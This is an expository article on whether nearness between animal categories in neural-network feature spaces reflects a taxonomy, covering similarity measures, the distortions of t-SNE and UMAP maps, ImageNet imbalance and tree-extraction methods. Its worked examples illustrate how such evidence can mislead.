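# Semantic Hierarchy in Learned Feature Spaces: Whether Nearness Between Animal Categories Reflects a Taxonomy

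## Feature spaces, categories and the claim about dogs and primates

A neural network that classifies photographs or continues a text turns each input into long lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for related things often lie close together. In networks trained on photographs, dog breeds lie in one region, other mammals lie nearby, and cars and musical instruments lie far away. This resembles the hierarchy people have long used, in which a Samoyed is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Researchers have therefore asked whether networks learn such a hierarchy from their training data. The answer depends a good deal on what the points are and how one measures the distance between them.

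### From a picture or a word to a point

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, enters a network as 150,528 numbers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers, applies a simple rule to each sum (commonly, replacing negative values with zero), and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training sets the weights. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is that input's activation vector at that layer. Each activation vector is a point in the layer's feature space, which has one axis for each number in the vector.

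A network therefore has as many feature spaces as it has layers, and two photographs can be neighbors in one and far apart in another. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) followed 90,000 photographs through ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. At the input, the photographs fell into two large groups, roughly light and dark. At layer 142, only about 10% of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbors belonged to the same class of object, but by the end of the network 72% did.

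A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and looks each one up in a table that holds one vector, called a word embedding, for each entry. The layers then adjust that vector according to the surrounding text. The word "seal" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about an Arctic animal and in one about an envelope, but ends up with different activation vectors.

### Measuring nearness

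Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity, the more usual measure in work on categories, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

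Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, and that they happened to measure fur, roundness and shine. (Real coordinates seldom have such clear meanings.) A dog might then be (4, 3, 0), a monkey (3, 4, 0) and a teapot (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. For the dog and the monkey the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and 24 divided by 25 gives a cosine of 0.96. Add a dim photograph of the same dog, whose vector points in the same direction but is a fifth as long, (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the comparisons come out like this:

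| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog and monkey | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| monkey and teapot | 0.48 | 5.10 |
| dog and teapot | 0.36 | 5.66 |
| dog and dim photograph of the dog | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Euclidean distance can place a photograph of a dog closer to one of a monkey than to a dim photograph of the same dog. Cosine similarity avoids this because it ignores vector length. The two measures give the same ranking for vectors of equal length, so the choice between them matters less once researchers have rescaled their vectors to the same length.

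Neither formula contains anything about meaning. If a layer's numbers mostly tracked background color, the cosine would mostly measure how similar the background colors are. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) is unusual in explicitly listing the assumption that cosine similarity is "a reasonable proxy for semantic relatedness."

### What the points stand for

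Doimo and colleagues compared single activations, one point per photograph. Comparing dogs and primates as categories requires one point for each category, usually the class mean, which is the average activation vector of all the examples of a class. Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2015), in *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, built class means from over a million activations per image, collected throughout GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-v1. They averaged between 11 and 32 photographs per class so that differences in brightness, scale and setting would partly cancel out. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, average for the same reason when they summarize the image patches that excite a single neuron, and found that 30 examples were enough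 for the average to stabilize. However, a mean doesn't show how widely the individual pictures scatter, so two class means can be close together even when the classes hardly overlap.

Feature spaces can also include words. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) places directions for words and for 1,000 image classes in one space and compares them by cosine, without fitting a translation between the two sets. One of its measures, neighbor purity, is the share of a noun's ten nearest neighbors, among 383 other nouns, that belong to the same category as the noun. A high score shows that nouns in the same category tend to be near one another. It doesn't show which categories are near each other, because a neighbor from a related category lowers the score as much as one from a distant category.

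The remaining kind of point comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single coordinates of an activation vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual explanation, which is that a model often needs to represent more things than it has coordinates. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned features, directions in feature space that each tend to stand for one recognizable property or thing. It computes

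$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes a poor copy. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each active feature adds a multiple of one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the copy, and that column is the feature's decoder direction. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $x$. For example, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used 12,288 features, eight times the length of the activation vector, for DINOv2, an image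 network that learns without labels.

Decoder directions have as many entries as activation vectors, so cosine similarity can be computed the same way. But each point now represents whatever feature the SAE found, which may not be an animal category. Hussein and colleagues map 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma language models, and many of these features concern programming. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, searched the features of one Gemma model for "fox". In layer after layer, they found features about the television channel Fox News rather than the animal, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbor.

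### WordNet and ImageNet

Most of the image experiments take their categories from ImageNet, which takes them from WordNet, a hand-built database of English that groups synonyms into synsets and links the synsets by "is a kind of." For example, a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi, and a corgi is a kind of dog. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes at the bottom of this hierarchy, with 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 for validation, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). Researchers can find broader labels for each class by following WordNet's links upward. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) arranges the classes in three levels, so that a Samoyed is a spitz and a spitz is a dog, while a gorilla is an ape and an ape is a primate. WordNet is thus the most common reference taxonomy, the hierarchy with which researchers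 compare a feature space, though it has faults in that role. Fine structure means the relations among close relatives, such as breeds of dog, and coarse structure means the relations among broad groups, such as animals and artifacts.

ImageNet covers the world unevenly. About 118 of its 1,000 classes are dogs. Doimo and colleagues count seven classes at the top of its hierarchy, but 95% of the images fall under just two of them, artifacts and animals, in a ratio of 55 to 45. A neighbor chosen at random would therefore be an animal more than 40% of the time, and any report that animals have animals as neighbors should include this baseline.

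### The observation and the claim

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) reports that dogs lie near primates in a map of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs made for Inception-v1. Animals and things occupy separate regions of the map, with fruit and vegetables in between. Within the animal region, a large cluster of domesticated animals, mainly dogs, passes into other mammals such as primates, and then into birds. Crustaceans and insects form their own groups nearby.

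To measure the distances behind this map, Adam and colleagues made many slight changes to the network's weights while keeping its overall performance good. After each change they recorded the loss on every photograph, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The distance between two photographs is 1 minus the correlation between their losses, so photographs whose losses rise and fall together are near each other. A short distance therefore means that two photographs depend on the weights in similar ways. It does not mean that their activation vectors are close, and Adam and colleagues say that how the two kinds of similarity are related is an open question.

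Photographs with the same label can end up close together on such a map merely because the network's final layer holds weights for that label. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly even from an untrained network because of this effect, so they removed every link between photographs of the same class. They then checked the remaining neighbors against WordNet. A photograph's 30 nearest neighbors shared a WordNet category with it more often than expected by chance, most markedly at middle depths of the hierarchy. This is good evidence that the neighborhoods carry some taxonomic information, but it is an aggregate result over all classes, and they identified the border between dogs and primates by looking at the map. The neighborhoods also changed with a setting that controls how far the weights may move from their trained values. Neighbors tended to match in color when the setting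 was loose and in WordNet category when it was tight.

Older work on ordinary feature spaces supports the same conclusion but does not single out primates. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the 118 dog classes clustered together, including Chihuahuas and huskies. For each class, they also ranked all the others, once by cosine similarity and once by WordNet distance. The average rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on the WordNet measure, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this strong, but it leaves plenty of room for the two rankings to disagree about particular classes.

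Finding that dogs lie near primates, and that mammals in general lie near one another, is not enough to show that a model holds a faithful semantic hierarchy, although people draw that conclusion from such results. The narrowest WordNet category containing both dogs and primates is placental mammals, while dogs, cats and bears also share the narrower category of carnivores. Closeness between dogs and primates therefore concerns only one branching point. In a faithful hierarchy, cats and bears would also have to lie closer to dogs than primates do.

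To get from the observation to the claim, one needs six premises. Each can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. Nearness on the plot is nearness in the space. A flat map of a space with hundreds of dimensions has to distort some distances, and Yan and colleagues warn that dissimilar features can end up side by side on one.

2. The distances form a tree. Every point has a nearest neighbor, whatever the arrangement. Points spaced evenly along a line have neighbors but no branches, and a sequence that passes from dogs to primates to birds could in principle be a line of that kind.

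3. The tree follows meaning and not only looks. Dogs and monkeys both have fur, four limbs and a face with two eyes. A network that sorted photographs purely by texture and shape might produce a tidy tree and still put primates next to dogs.

4. The tree holds at broad levels as well as fine ones. In the middle layers of ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues found two dominant groups that leaned toward animals and artifacts, while the grouping bore no relation to the individual classes. The opposite is just as conceivable: a space that keeps the terriers together and scatters the families of mammals among the vehicles.

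5. The arrangement survives training. An ordinary classifier learns from 1,000 separate labels, and its training penalty does not treat "gorilla" as a better wrong answer for a Samoyed than "teapot." Nothing in the labels themselves rewards the network for keeping dogs near primates, so an arrangement that is visible at one stage could fade later.

6. The model uses it. An observer can measure distances that play no part in the network's answers. Even the distances of Adam and colleagues, which start from the network's own errors, show correlation and not causation, as they themselves point out.

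## Nearness on a map and nearness in the space

Most observations of animal regions come from two-dimensional plots, which reduce hundreds of coordinates to two. A well-known example is the activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They made it for InceptionV1, the classifier that Adam and colleagues later used for their map of dogs and primates.

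### The activation atlas

InceptionV1 processes an image in overlapping patches, and each layer produces one activation vector per patch. Carter and colleagues ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept the vector of one random patch from each, avoiding the edges. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange these vectors, which can have 512 entries each, on a plane. They then drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell. To show what each average represented, they generated an image that would produce a similar vector. They also labeled each cell with the class whose score its average vector raised most.

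The article describes a vague "mammalian" area at a layer called mixed4a. A post of the same title on Google's research blog (Carter, 2019) includes a picture of this area, and its description mentions dog and primate faces that gradually change into one another. By the next layer, mixed4b, animals and people had separated, with some fruit and other food between them. From mixed4c to mixed4e, the regions sharpened into what the article calls "peninsulas."

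This partly resembles a taxonomy taking shape from the top down. People are primates, so a map that followed biological descent would keep them beside the apes, but this one doesn't. The atlas also shows patches rather than whole animals, and at mixed4c much of their order follows body parts and scenery. The top left corner has eyes, fur and noses of no particular mammal. Below it are different kinds of fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground with no animal on it, and finally beaches and water.

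In the watery part of the atlas, the labels "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" mix with "starfish" and "stingray." The images in those cells show water and no animals. The labels mean that a patch of water raises the score for hippopotamus, as it does for starfish. They don't show that the network confuses the two animals, or where patches of hippopotamus skin lie.

Carter and colleagues also traced paths across the atlas, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs. They warn that they drew these paths afterwards, on the projection, and don't necessarily know what happens along them in the original space. The same warning applies to a gradual passage from dog faces to primate faces. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists nonexistent trajectories and exaggerated differences between clusters among the known faults of such maps. Readers also can't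 follow a region from layer to layer, because similar features land in random places in each new atlas.

They tried clustering the activations with standard algorithms such as k-means, but found the resulting images subjectively worse and harder to interpret. That was a sensible reason to prefer UMAP for an exploratory tool, but it means they chose the atlas's form partly for readability.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

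The two most popular algorithms for such maps are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, from 2008) and UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, from 2018). Both try out positions on the plane and improve them step by step. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) write out the t-SNE procedure in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. It begins by converting the distances from each point $x_i$ into weights that add up to 1:

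$$P_{j|i}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}},\qquad w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, so close points get large weights. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point: the user sets a number called the perplexity, roughly how many neighbors should count, and the algorithm finds the width that matches it. Next, t-SNE averages the two directions, so that each pair of points has a single weight:

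$$P_{ij}=\frac{P_{i|j}+P_{j|i}}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of points. It computes a similar weight from the positions $y_i$ on the map, using a curve that falls off more slowly with distance:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the points on the map to make the following sum as small as it can:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

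The factor $P_{ij}$ in front of the logarithm explains most of the strengths and weaknesses of these maps. For example, if a photograph of a husky has $\sigma_i=1$ and lies at distance 1 from another husky, 5 from a monkey and 10 from a teapot, the weights of those three before division by the total are about 0.61, 0.000004 and $2\times10^{-22}$. Placing the two huskies far apart on the map would incur a heavy penalty. The monkey and the teapot have almost no weight, so swapping their places on the map hardly changes the first husky's own terms, even though the teapot is twice as far away in the original space.

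Distant groups still affect each other a little. The $Q_{ij}$ have a fixed total, so pairs that are close on the map but are not neighbors in the space take up part of it and are pushed apart. Chains of intermediate neighbors can also keep two groups on the same side of a map. But the sum does not directly require dogs to lie closer to primates than to teapots.

UMAP first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbors. It then looks for a layout whose own neighbor graph closely matches the first, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch (Jeon, Park and colleagues, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, 2026). The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes t-SNE and UMAP as physical systems in which neighbors attract each other, all points repel each other, and the points move until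 the forces balance. UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, so its clusters are tighter.

These methods neglect large distances deliberately. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that two or three dimensions can't reproduce all the distances, so these methods distort the large ones instead of spreading the distortion evenly. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) describes losing the largest structures as the trade-off for revealing finer clusters.

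De Bodt and colleagues mapped 23,800 cells from the mouse brain, whose types, families and broad classes form a real hierarchy. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, clearly showed the three broad classes. t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen separate families, but not how the families combine into classes. If the same happened with ImageNet, a map could show dogs and primates as neat groups while their positions relative to each other meant very little.

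PCA isn't always a usable alternative. The same team mapped vectors that a language model had produced from 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia. The PCA map was a blur, and its top two directions captured less than 7% of the variation. The t-SNE and UMAP maps showed recognizable topics such as mathematics and video games.

### Why equal distances cannot survive

Four points are the fewest whose distances a flat map may have to distort. Three points can all be the same distance apart on a plane, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that same distance from the other three needs a third dimension, where it forms the top of a triangular pyramid. In general, $k$ dimensions allow at most $k+1$ equidistant points.

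Suppose a network's class means for dog, monkey, cat and teapot are all 1 unit apart, so the space contains no hierarchy among them. The most even way to draw them on a plane is a square, with sides of 1 and diagonals of about 1.41. If the dog is diagonally opposite the teapot, with the monkey and cat beside it, the animals appear to form a group. A drawing with the dog opposite the cat and beside the teapot would be equally accurate.

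The distortion grows with the number of points. If 1,000 equidistant classes are drawn on a flat map with the closest pair 1 unit apart, discs of diameter 1 centered on the points do not overlap, and they all fit in a region 1 unit wider than the map. Comparing areas shows that the map must be at least $\sqrt{1000}-1$, or about 31, units across, so some pairs look more than 30 times as far apart as others, although all the true distances are equal. This case matters for image classifiers because long training on labels tends to push class means toward equal spacing.

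Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on 200 equidistant points. When they changed the squared distances by 1% or less, t-SNE produced very different maps depending on the changes they chose. They also proved that t-SNE can produce any of its possible maps from points arbitrarily close to equidistant. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same 200 points.

This follows from the formula for $P_{j|i}$, because adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose a dog lies at distance 1 from another dog and at distance 2 from a monkey. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The monkey was twice as far away as the other dog and is now about 1.5% farther, but the map stays the same if all the other squared distances also increase by 100.

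The order of the neighbors does not change either. The other dog is closer than the monkey in both cases, so a map of nearly equidistant classes may still correctly show which classes are nearest to each other. But it cannot show how much nearer they are, and a difference of 1.5% is poor evidence for a strong division between kinds of animal.

### How much distortion to expect in practice

These proofs show what can happen, and some of their examples are deliberately contrived. Other proofs favor t-SNE. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original space. But it is unsafe to infer from separate clusters on the map that the clusters are also separate in the original space.

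In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) used t-SNE to map features that the network ResNet-18 extracted from photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The network spread its predictions for some photographs over several classes, yet many of these ambiguous photographs sat inside well-separated clusters on the map. A low perplexity setting also broke the map into small clusters with no counterpart in the data. A clean gap between dogs and primates on a map can therefore appear even when the two overlap considerably in the feature space, and a small island of terriers may be an artifact of the perplexity setting.

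Cell biologists have measured this distortion most thoroughly, because they use these maps constantly. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbors on the map. The comparison used Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distances were consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 entries.

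Another of their tests is closer to the question about dogs and primates. For each type of cell, they ranked the other types from nearest to farthest and checked whether the map gave the same ranking as the original data. The correlations were 0.4 or lower, and some were negative. In small groups of cells where the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was known, they found that mapping increased this ratio 4-fold to 200-fold. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

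Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) disagreed in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They confirmed that t-SNE and UMAP preserve distances badly, and that the maps kept fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbors. But a cell's type could be predicted correctly from its neighbors on the map more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% on a two-dimensional PCA plot. The map often replaced a cell's true neighbors with other cells of the same type. The type labels came from clustering, which might have favored t-SNE and UMAP, so the three researchers repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

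The two sides measure different things, and both results seem right. They suggest that a map of animal categories is fairly good evidence that dogs form a group, but weak evidence about which group lies next to them. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes the relative positions of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP as "largely arbitrary." That is a little too strong where chains of neighbors connect two groups, but it is a sensible starting assumption.

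Better algorithms will probably not remove the problem. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied layouts that only have to keep neighbors close and non-neighbors apart. They proved that for nearly all possible neighbor graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are too few for large datasets. This doesn't prove that any particular map of animals is wrong, because the neighbor graph of a real network is not chosen at random and some simple patterns fit easily on a plane. However, they found that the limit also holds for random graphs with clear clusters.

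People still draw conclusions from the maps that the maps can't support. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Most researchers who used a map to find neighbors or clusters had chosen a suitable method, but those who compared clusters' densities or the distances between them often had not. Maps of SAE features can be misleading too. Yan and colleagues found two features, both about music albums, that were nearest neighbors in the original space but not on the UMAP plot.

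### Checks in the original space

Biologists on both sides of the argument agree that a pattern seen on a map needs confirmation in the original data. For dogs and primates, the most direct check is to list each class's nearest neighbors by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, with the actual values. The values matter because a husky listed just after macaque among baboon's neighbors could be almost as similar to baboon (a cosine similarity of 0.92, against 0.93 for macaque) or much less similar (0.40). Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues computed their rank correlations from the full vectors, so the distortions of flat maps do not affect them. Those distortions could have affected the border between dogs and primates that Adam and colleagues saw on their map.

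If there is a map, one can calculate how much of the neighborhood it preserves. Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbors of point $i$ in the space and $M_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbors on the map. The preserved share, or neighbor recall, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

Random placement would give a recall of about $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.3% for a map of 10,000 photographs with $k=30$. A map with a recall of 30% would be 100 times better than chance and still have 21 wrong neighbors out of every 30. Because recall is averaged over individual photographs, the test that Chari and Pachter used on cell types is also worth using. It ranks the groups by distance in the space and on the map, then compares the rankings.

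Another check is to repeat the map with different random seeds, perplexities and numbers of neighbors. De Bodt and colleagues note that both algorithms can settle into different layouts from different starting positions. If a border between dogs and primates disappears under a new seed, it is not worth explaining. A border that survives deserves more attention, but stability alone is weak evidence because many programs start from the same PCA layout each time and may repeat the same mistake. Readers often can't judge stability themselves because nearly all the studies that Jeon and colleagues examined did not report their settings.

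#### Subtracting the mean

Comparisons in the original space can also mislead, because cosine similarity depends on where the zero point is. Many layers of an image network output no negative numbers, so the cosine between any two of their activation vectors can't fall below 0. If the vectors share a large common part, every pair looks similar. Subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one removes that part.

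The toy vectors for the dog (4, 3, 0), the monkey (3, 4, 0) and the teapot (0, 3, 4) show the effect. Suppose the layer added 20 to every number, for reasons that have nothing to do with the object:

| Pair | Original cosine | After adding 20 to every number | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and monkey | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| monkey and teapot | 0.48 | 0.991 | −0.92 |
| dog and teapot | 0.36 | 0.989 | −0.95 |

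With 20 added, the cosine between a dog and a teapot is 0.989, which makes them look nearly identical. Subtracting the mean gives the values in the last column whether or not the layer added the 20. Neither step changes Euclidean distances, which depend only on differences between vectors.

Subtracting the mean makes the cosine between two categories depend on what else is in the dataset. If the set contained only the dog and the monkey, their mean would lie halfway between them and their cosine would become −1. A high cosine after subtraction therefore means that two categories differ from the average in the same way, and any report of a high cosine should state which average was subtracted.

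#### Points that are near everything

Some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbors of many other points. The simplest example is a point at the center of the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their overall mean. It became the nearest neighbor of most of the other points, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map.

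In a single cluster where each of 2,000 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, for example, a typical point lies about $\sqrt{2000}$, or 45, units from the center, while two typical points lie about $\sqrt{4000}$, or 63, units apart. The center is therefore closer to nearly every point than any other point is. Real data can behave similarly. For 2,225 BBC news articles represented by a language model, adding 220 points like this center could halve a standard score for how well the map separated the five topics.

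Hubs are particularly hard to show on a flat map. A hub may have many neighbors that are not neighbors of one another, but on a plane, at most five points can lie within a given distance of the hub while all staying farther than that from each other. With six or more, the map must place at least one neighbor too far from the hub or two neighbors too close together.

In an image dataset, a hub might be a blurred photograph or a class with very mixed contents. Counting how often each point appears in the other points' nearest-neighbor lists reveals the hubs. If each list has 30 entries, the average count is 30, so a photograph that appears in 2,000 lists stands out. If dogs and primates are neighbors only because a few such photographs appear in both groups' lists, those photographs explain the finding. The sensible test is to remove them, or subtract the mean, and see whether the two groups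 remain close.

### The weight of dogs in ImageNet

Even a perfect map of ImageNet would have a large dog region, because 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs. Another 20 are primates, including two lemurs that some counts leave out. If the million photographs in the activation atlas followed these proportions, about 118,000 came from dog classes and 20,000 from primate classes.

The area of a region on a t-SNE or UMAP map depends more on how many classes it contains than on how varied the animals are. *t-viSNE* (2020) demonstrates this with three artificial clusters of different spread. PCA shows the differences, while t-SNE draws all three at about the same size because it adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ to the crowding around each point. The 118 dog classes may occupy a small, dense part of the feature space, since breeds differ less than species of monkey do in many respects. On the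 map they would still cover a wide area, and so border on more of the other classes.

The imbalance also affects neighbor lists in the original space. ImageNet has 218 mammal classes, and 118 of the 198 non-primate classes are dogs. If a network recognized mammals but made no distinction among the non-primates, and each class had the same number of photographs, the nearest non-primate mammal to a photograph of a monkey would be a dog about 60% of the time. A report that dogs are the closest neighbors of primates should be compared with that 60%, not with the 12% of all ImageNet classes that are dogs.

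The same problem affects the most important comparison for a faithful hierarchy, which should place bears closer to dogs than primates are. ImageNet has 20 primate classes and only four bear classes, so a dog's neighbor list has five times as many chances to include a primate as a bear. Using class means instead of photographs doesn't help, because the number of classes in each group stays the same. Comparing the average distance over all dog–bear pairs with the average over all dog–primate pairs is fairer, since adding classes to a group does not in itself lower its average distance.

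## What makes a set of distances a hierarchy, and which hierarchy to compare with

Checking whether dogs are nearer to bears than to primates tests one branching point, but the distances form a hierarchy only if similar relations hold for every group of classes.

### Neighborhoods, clusters and trees

A point's neighborhood is the list of points closest to it. A cluster is a set of points that are closer to one another than to the points outside it. A tree is a collection of clusters in which any two are either nested or separate. Dogs, carnivores and mammals fit into one tree because each group lies inside the next. Carnivores and sea animals can't both belong to the same tree, because seals are in both groups, while dogs are only carnivores and whales only sea animals. A dog cluster beside a primate cluster is evidence of two clusters. The pair forms a larger cluster only if there is also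 a gap between it and everything else.

Distances match the levels of a tree exactly if they are ultrametric, which means that any three points $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy

$$d(x,z)\le\max\{d(x,y),\,d(y,z)\}$$

In other words, the two largest of the three distances are equal. Evolutionary time has this property. According to *Evolutionary history of Carnivora (Mammalia, Laurasiatheria) inferred from mitochondrial genomes*, the dog's lineage separated from the seal's in the Eocene, 56 to 34 million years ago. *Chromosome-level Genome Assembly of the High-altitude Leopard (Panthera pardus)* uses a date of 91 to 101 million years ago for the split between cats and humans. Dogs and seals are carnivores like cats, so both their lineages separated from the monkey's at that split. The dog and the seal are therefore equally far from the monkey in time, and closer to each other than to the monkey.

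Points that are all the same distance apart also satisfy the condition, but their tree is trivial, with every class attached directly to the root. Distances are therefore good evidence of a hierarchy only if they fall into clearly different levels.

### Clustering always returns a tree

Researchers usually extract a tree by agglomerative clustering. The algorithm starts with each class as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. In the average-linkage version, the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one member in each. The algorithm returns a tree for any input, even if the data contain no hierarchy.

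Suppose that four class means lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3. The points at 0 and 1 are closest and merge at a distance of 1. The point at 2.1 is now 1.6 from that pair on average and only 1.2 from the point at 3.3, so these two merge next. The two pairs merge last, at 2.2, the average of 2.1, 3.3, 1.1 and 2.3. The cophenetic distance between two points is the height at which they first share a cluster:

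| Pair | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2.1 | 2.1 and 3.3 | 0 and 2.1 | 1 and 3.3 | 0 and 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the line | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Cophenetic distance | 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The points at 1 and 2.1 are 1.1 apart on the line but 2.2 apart in the tree. The tree pairs the point at 2.1 with the one at 3.3, although the point at 1 is nearer. Moving the point at 2.1 to 1.9 is enough to change the tree, because the two middle points then merge first and the outer ones join them one at a time. Single linkage, which uses the closest pair between two clusters instead of the average, adds the original points one by one from left to right.

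The cophenetic correlation measures how well a tree reproduces the distances it came from. It is the ordinary correlation, over all pairs of points, between the original distances $d_{ij}$ and the cophenetic distances $t_{ij}$:

$$c=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}$$

Here $\bar d$ and $\bar t$ are the averages. Ultrametric distances with more than one level give a correlation of 1. The four points on the line give 0.63, although they contain no branches. A value of 0.6 for a set of animal classes would therefore be weak evidence of a hierarchy, and any reported value should be compared with values from data that have no hierarchy.

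An untrained network can serve as that comparison. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues (2023) measured which neurons in an image classifier tend to be active together, used these associations to build one vector per class, and clustered the vectors into trees. They checked the trees against WordNet with an F-score, which combines the share of extracted links that are correct with the share of correct links that were extracted. For direct parent–child links among ImageNet classes, VGG-16 scored 0.47 after training and 0.22 before. For links between a class and any of its ancestors, it scored 0.41 after training and 0.03 before.

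So training clearly adds taxonomic structure, but these are the best scores from many combinations of settings, and Horta and colleagues named the clusters by matching them to WordNet's groups. That probably explains how an untrained network reached 0.22. They also point out that one score for a whole taxonomy can hide differences between its parts, since a tree may be adequate for dogs but poor for primates.

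### Which tree counts as correct

WordNet, evolutionary descent and everyday categories agree that a dog is more like a wolf than like a shark. They disagree about many of the cases in between:

| Animal | By descent | In WordNet | In everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | carnivore, closest to the wolf | canine and domestic animal | pet |
| wolf | carnivore, closest to the dog | canine | wild animal |
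| seal | carnivore, on the dog's side of the order | aquatic mammal | sea animal |
| monkey | primate, in a larger group with rodents and rabbits | primate | wild or zoo animal |
| rabbit | in the same larger group as monkeys | lagomorph | pet or farm animal |
| bat | in the same larger group as dogs | bat | flying animal |
| whale | in the dog's larger group, near cattle | aquatic mammal | sea animal |
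| shark | cartilaginous fish | cartilaginous fish | sea animal |

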